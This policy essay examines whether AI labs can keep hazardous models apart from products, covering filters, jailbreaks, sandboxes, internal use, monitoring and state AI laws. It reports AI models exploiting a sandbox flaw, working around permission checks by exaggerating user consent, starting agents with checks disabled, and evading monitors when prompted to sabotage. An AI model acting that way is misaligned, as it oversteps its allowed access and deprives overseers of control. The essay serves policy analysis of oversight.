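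Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees who are raising the alarm. Those employees could testify under oath about whether anyone at either company had shortened a test, or let one continue, to meet a launch date. The labs' published reviews do not address this question.

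## Can an AI lab keep hazardous models apart from its products?

An AI lab's most hazardous model is often also its main product, so the lab can't keep the two apart. A drug maker can move penicillin to a separate building because penicillin and blood-pressure tablets are different substances. For a shared model, rules about who may use it and who approves its use fit better than rules about buildings and equipment.

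### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes them as the same underlying model, differing only in their safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that filters check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Fable 5 either refuses a flagged request or hands it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

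Anthropic did the same with the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September. Its *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have identical weights. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. But Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to every customer on its Enterprise plan, so a company that could not get direct access to the hazardous model can buy a service that runs on it. Claude Security scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests patches for a person to review, and this narrow range of functions is its protection against misuse.

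OpenAI similarly separated public from restricted access to GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show how an attacker could use a flaw. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak, a programme for defenders.

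OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits by default and 92% with an access level called Daybreak Blue. With that access, it still completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate set of advanced cyber tasks. A lab can therefore control quite precisely which of a model's abilities different customers can use. In the same month, OpenAI used Astra to power dots, its always-on assistants for everyday tasks.

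Separation that relies on filters can fail suddenly, because a user who finds a trick that defeats them can use much of what the hazardous model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute, testing the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release.

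Astra resists such tricks much better, refusing 91.5% of a set of hostile cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI ran this test without the extra filters that protect its products, so the true figure should be lower. But when attackers can keep trying, a separation that depends on refusals needs a very low failure rate.

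Filters on subjects such as biology also protect mainly against misuse by customers. They do little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions during harmless work. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same model, so both products should carry this hazard to about the same degree. A fault that ordinary users find in Fable therefore probably exists in Mythos too, which makes the case for a shared organisation stronger here than it would be if the ordinary product were a picture editor.

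The problem also affects standard ways of managing risk, which begin by stating what a system is for and where its boundaries lie. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI standards predate general-purpose models and assume narrower systems. A refinery manager can list the refinery's hazardous units, but whether a particular use of Astra is hazardous depends on who is using it and with which safeguards and tools.

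### What a lab could still separate

A lab could start by restricting access to the hazardous model's weights. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights it saves during training, and has tightened access to them. Anthropic also guards its weights against theft, but it can't keep Mythos 5.1's weights separate from its products because it uses the same weights to serve Fable 5.1's customers.

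Someone can also misuse a hazardous model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. The Next Web reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

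To judge how well a lab controls access, an outsider would need to know how many people and programs can use each hazardous model and how often somebody has abused that access. OpenAI's public description of its security controls includes neither number. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards private, partly because the details could help attackers.

Test environments are easier to separate because a lab can run a dangerous test on computers that aren't connected to anything else. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised isolated environments for its more capable models, with limits on their networks and tools. It also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers.

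How long such barriers hold depends on the model they contain. OpenAI built 22 exercises around the kinds of software it uses in its own systems, including programs that control what leaves a network. Astra broke into the software in 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one. OpenAI says its security also relies on other layers around these components. Still, a lab that tested its barriers against Sol would have learned little about whether they could contain Astra. In an outside partner's test, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

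Outsiders usually have to take the word of labs or their contractors that a test was isolated. Irregular, the contractor involved in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, also tested Astra. OpenAI writes that Irregular "reported" using sandboxes without public internet access. That may well be true, but Anthropic also believed that its own tests had no such access. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about those tests, including whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

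Separating staff would be much harder, because a lab that copied the Air Force's missile wings would have to take its best tool away from most of its employees. Anthropic's researchers and engineers used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release. OpenAI's account of its internal protections for Astra covers encryption, monitoring and tests, but not dedicated staff.

A lab could more easily have separate people do the checking. Anthropic gave an internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it had removed from the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview. Such a team can criticise a launch without having worked on it. Outsiders can't tell whether the team members' promotions depend on the people they criticise, or how often their criticism has led those people to change their plans.

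A separate computing budget would protect safety work from other teams' demands, but only if the lab kept to it. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows how hard it is to check whether a lab does. For Astra, OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A thousand such chips could do that in a little over eight days. The whole effort took more, because the figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI doesn't publish the total computing it used for Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether this was generous. A lab could show this without revealing its total by publishing the share of computing that goes to safety work on its hazardous models and having an auditor confirm it.

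The decision to train or release a model is the easiest thing to separate, because it can be separated even if the hazardous model and the product share weights. One person can develop Astra and another can refuse to release it. OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch. Transformer objects that this leaves a private company "grading its own homework".

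Outside testers have helped with these decisions, but on limited evidence. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had judged the ability of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, mainly by surveying 16 of its staff.

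Submarine certifiers can look at a weld and its test record. An official approving a new AI model would have weaker evidence, because the best models now get top marks on many of the tests. Independence would still help, since an official with no interest in the launch could treat missing evidence as a reason to wait. But the official would have to rely more on judgement than a submarine certifier does, which leaves more room for pressure.

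### When the lab itself uses the model

Internal deployment is the hardest case for separation, because the hazardous model becomes a tool for making ordinary products. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, put the share for May at more than 80%. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure Claude's share of the code rather than its share of the work. A person may spend longer deciding what to build than Claude spends writing the code.

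A lab can keep a model off the market and still use it in work on its products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data. Anthropic found the model noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. But the company was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

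Model-generated training data is another link between a lab's hazardous models and its products. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 partly on text from other models. It doesn't name those models, so customers can't tell whether the model they use was trained on text from a restricted one.

Staff may also use a hazardous model in more dangerous ways than customers do. A customer who asks Fable to fix a web page gives it access to that page, whereas an engineer at the lab may give a model access to the code that trains its successor or to the system that monitors it. The filters for weapons questions do not apply to either task.

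Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and has published some of its findings. On rare occasions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had allowed. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic says these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and that the model was trying to finish its assigned task. A rate of 0.01% is low, but it would still mean a thousand cases a month at a company whose staff generated ten million outputs a month (an invented figure). Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model could access in the worst cases.

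OpenAI has gone further towards treating internal use as a kind of release. Astra had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it widely as a coding agent, and OpenAI then limited its use for an initial period. Monitors run whenever Astra uses tools and can alert a person to stop the work.

These rules create a checkpoint between training a model and giving it to product teams, which is a modest form of separation. The Astra system card doesn't say how long the restricted period lasted, who could use the model during that time, or who could shorten it. A product team waiting for a better coding tool would have a reason to ask for a shorter period.

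Internal use also improved a product safeguard. OpenAI based its system for detecting misaligned behaviour by customers' agents on the one it had built for its own staff. But the customer version does not cover every way that software developers can connect to Astra, and because it runs while the agent is acting, a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes.

Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But if a lab gives a hazardous model to all its engineers because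 it expects the monitors to catch any trouble, it is relying on a safeguard that worked better on the previous model.

A lab could ban its hazardous models from all product work. That would slow product development, and the lab's safety researchers would want an exemption, since they use the same models to find faults. A narrower rule would let the model write product code but require a person outside the product team to approve any change it made to its own monitors, sandbox or permissions. The Navy's submarine programme controls work on critical parts in much the same way.

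Outsiders know about much of this only because the labs chose to tell them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### A lab with no products

A lab could avoid the problem by selling nothing. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe AI far more capable than people. They argued that this would keep product cycles from distracting them and protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

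The company raised $1 billion in 2024 and, according to press reports, another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left in mid-2025 and Sutskever became chief executive. By the end of that year the company had released no model and published no frontier safety framework.

Sutskever had also become less sure about going straight to superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the plan might change if the work took a long time, and that there was value in letting people see powerful AI at work. He thought even a company that went straight for its goal would have to release the result gradually. He compared AI with aircraft and the Linux operating system, which became more reliable largely because people used them and fixed the failures they found. OpenAI gives much the same reason for iterative deployment, but the argument is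 more persuasive coming from Sutskever because he had built a company on avoiding products.

A lab without products has no customers to find faults and no misuse team that deals with real attackers every day. It has no sales to pay for safeguards, so it depends on investors who will eventually want a return.

Researchers at a lab without products can still hurry out of rivalry or ambition. Outsiders have even less evidence about Safe Superintelligence than about labs that also sell products, because a company that releases nothing publishes no system cards and has no users to complain. Its record so far therefore can't show whether a lab without products takes more care.

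### What the laws and codes require

Labs that operate in Europe can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The code is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the makers of the most capable models. Makers that sign it have to give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of evidence for a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for the staff who assess risks, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns, which would measure safety climate.

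The code comes closest to a separation rule when it advises that the executive who oversees how the company monitors severe risks should not also be responsible for core business such as research or product development. It doesn't require separate teams, computers or budgets for hazardous models.

It also lets a developer skip some work, such as independent outside evaluation, for models that are about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. This leaves more effort for the cases that need it, but it relies on the developer comparing the models correctly. A rule like this could help a lab with a small, weak model for summarising emails. It would help less with a product like Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as the hazardous model.

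California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally could get around the company's controls. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, so they mainly help regulators.

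SB 53 could give legal force to a separation rule that a lab adopted voluntarily, though it doesn't require developers to keep hazardous models apart from products. If Anthropic's framework said that nobody with a sales target could vote on the release of a hazardous model, the company would have to follow that rule or publish a change and its reasons. California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. That penalty is small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but a public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

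New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Faster reporting might have shortened the weeks in which warnings at OpenAI failed to reach the right people, but only if someone had recognised the warnings as a reportable incident. The act lets developers decide whether to separate hazardous models from their products.

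Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits. Transformer described a related Illinois bill in April 2026 as building on the California and New York laws by verifying that companies comply with their own safety policies. Such an audit could answer several questions that system cards leave open, such as who can use a hazardous model and whether anyone has overruled the safety staff. But an auditor who checks a lab against its own policy can't fault it for breaking a separation rule it never adopted.

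The American laws also have a gap for labs without products. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company like Safe Superintelligence could train a very hazardous model, use it only internally, and escape most of those duties because it sold nothing. Lawmakers apparently used revenue to identify developers large enough to regulate, but revenue can be a poor indicator of who has hazardous models. If more labs kept their strongest models internal and left sales to separate companies, the law would need to combine the companies' revenue or measure the hazard directly.
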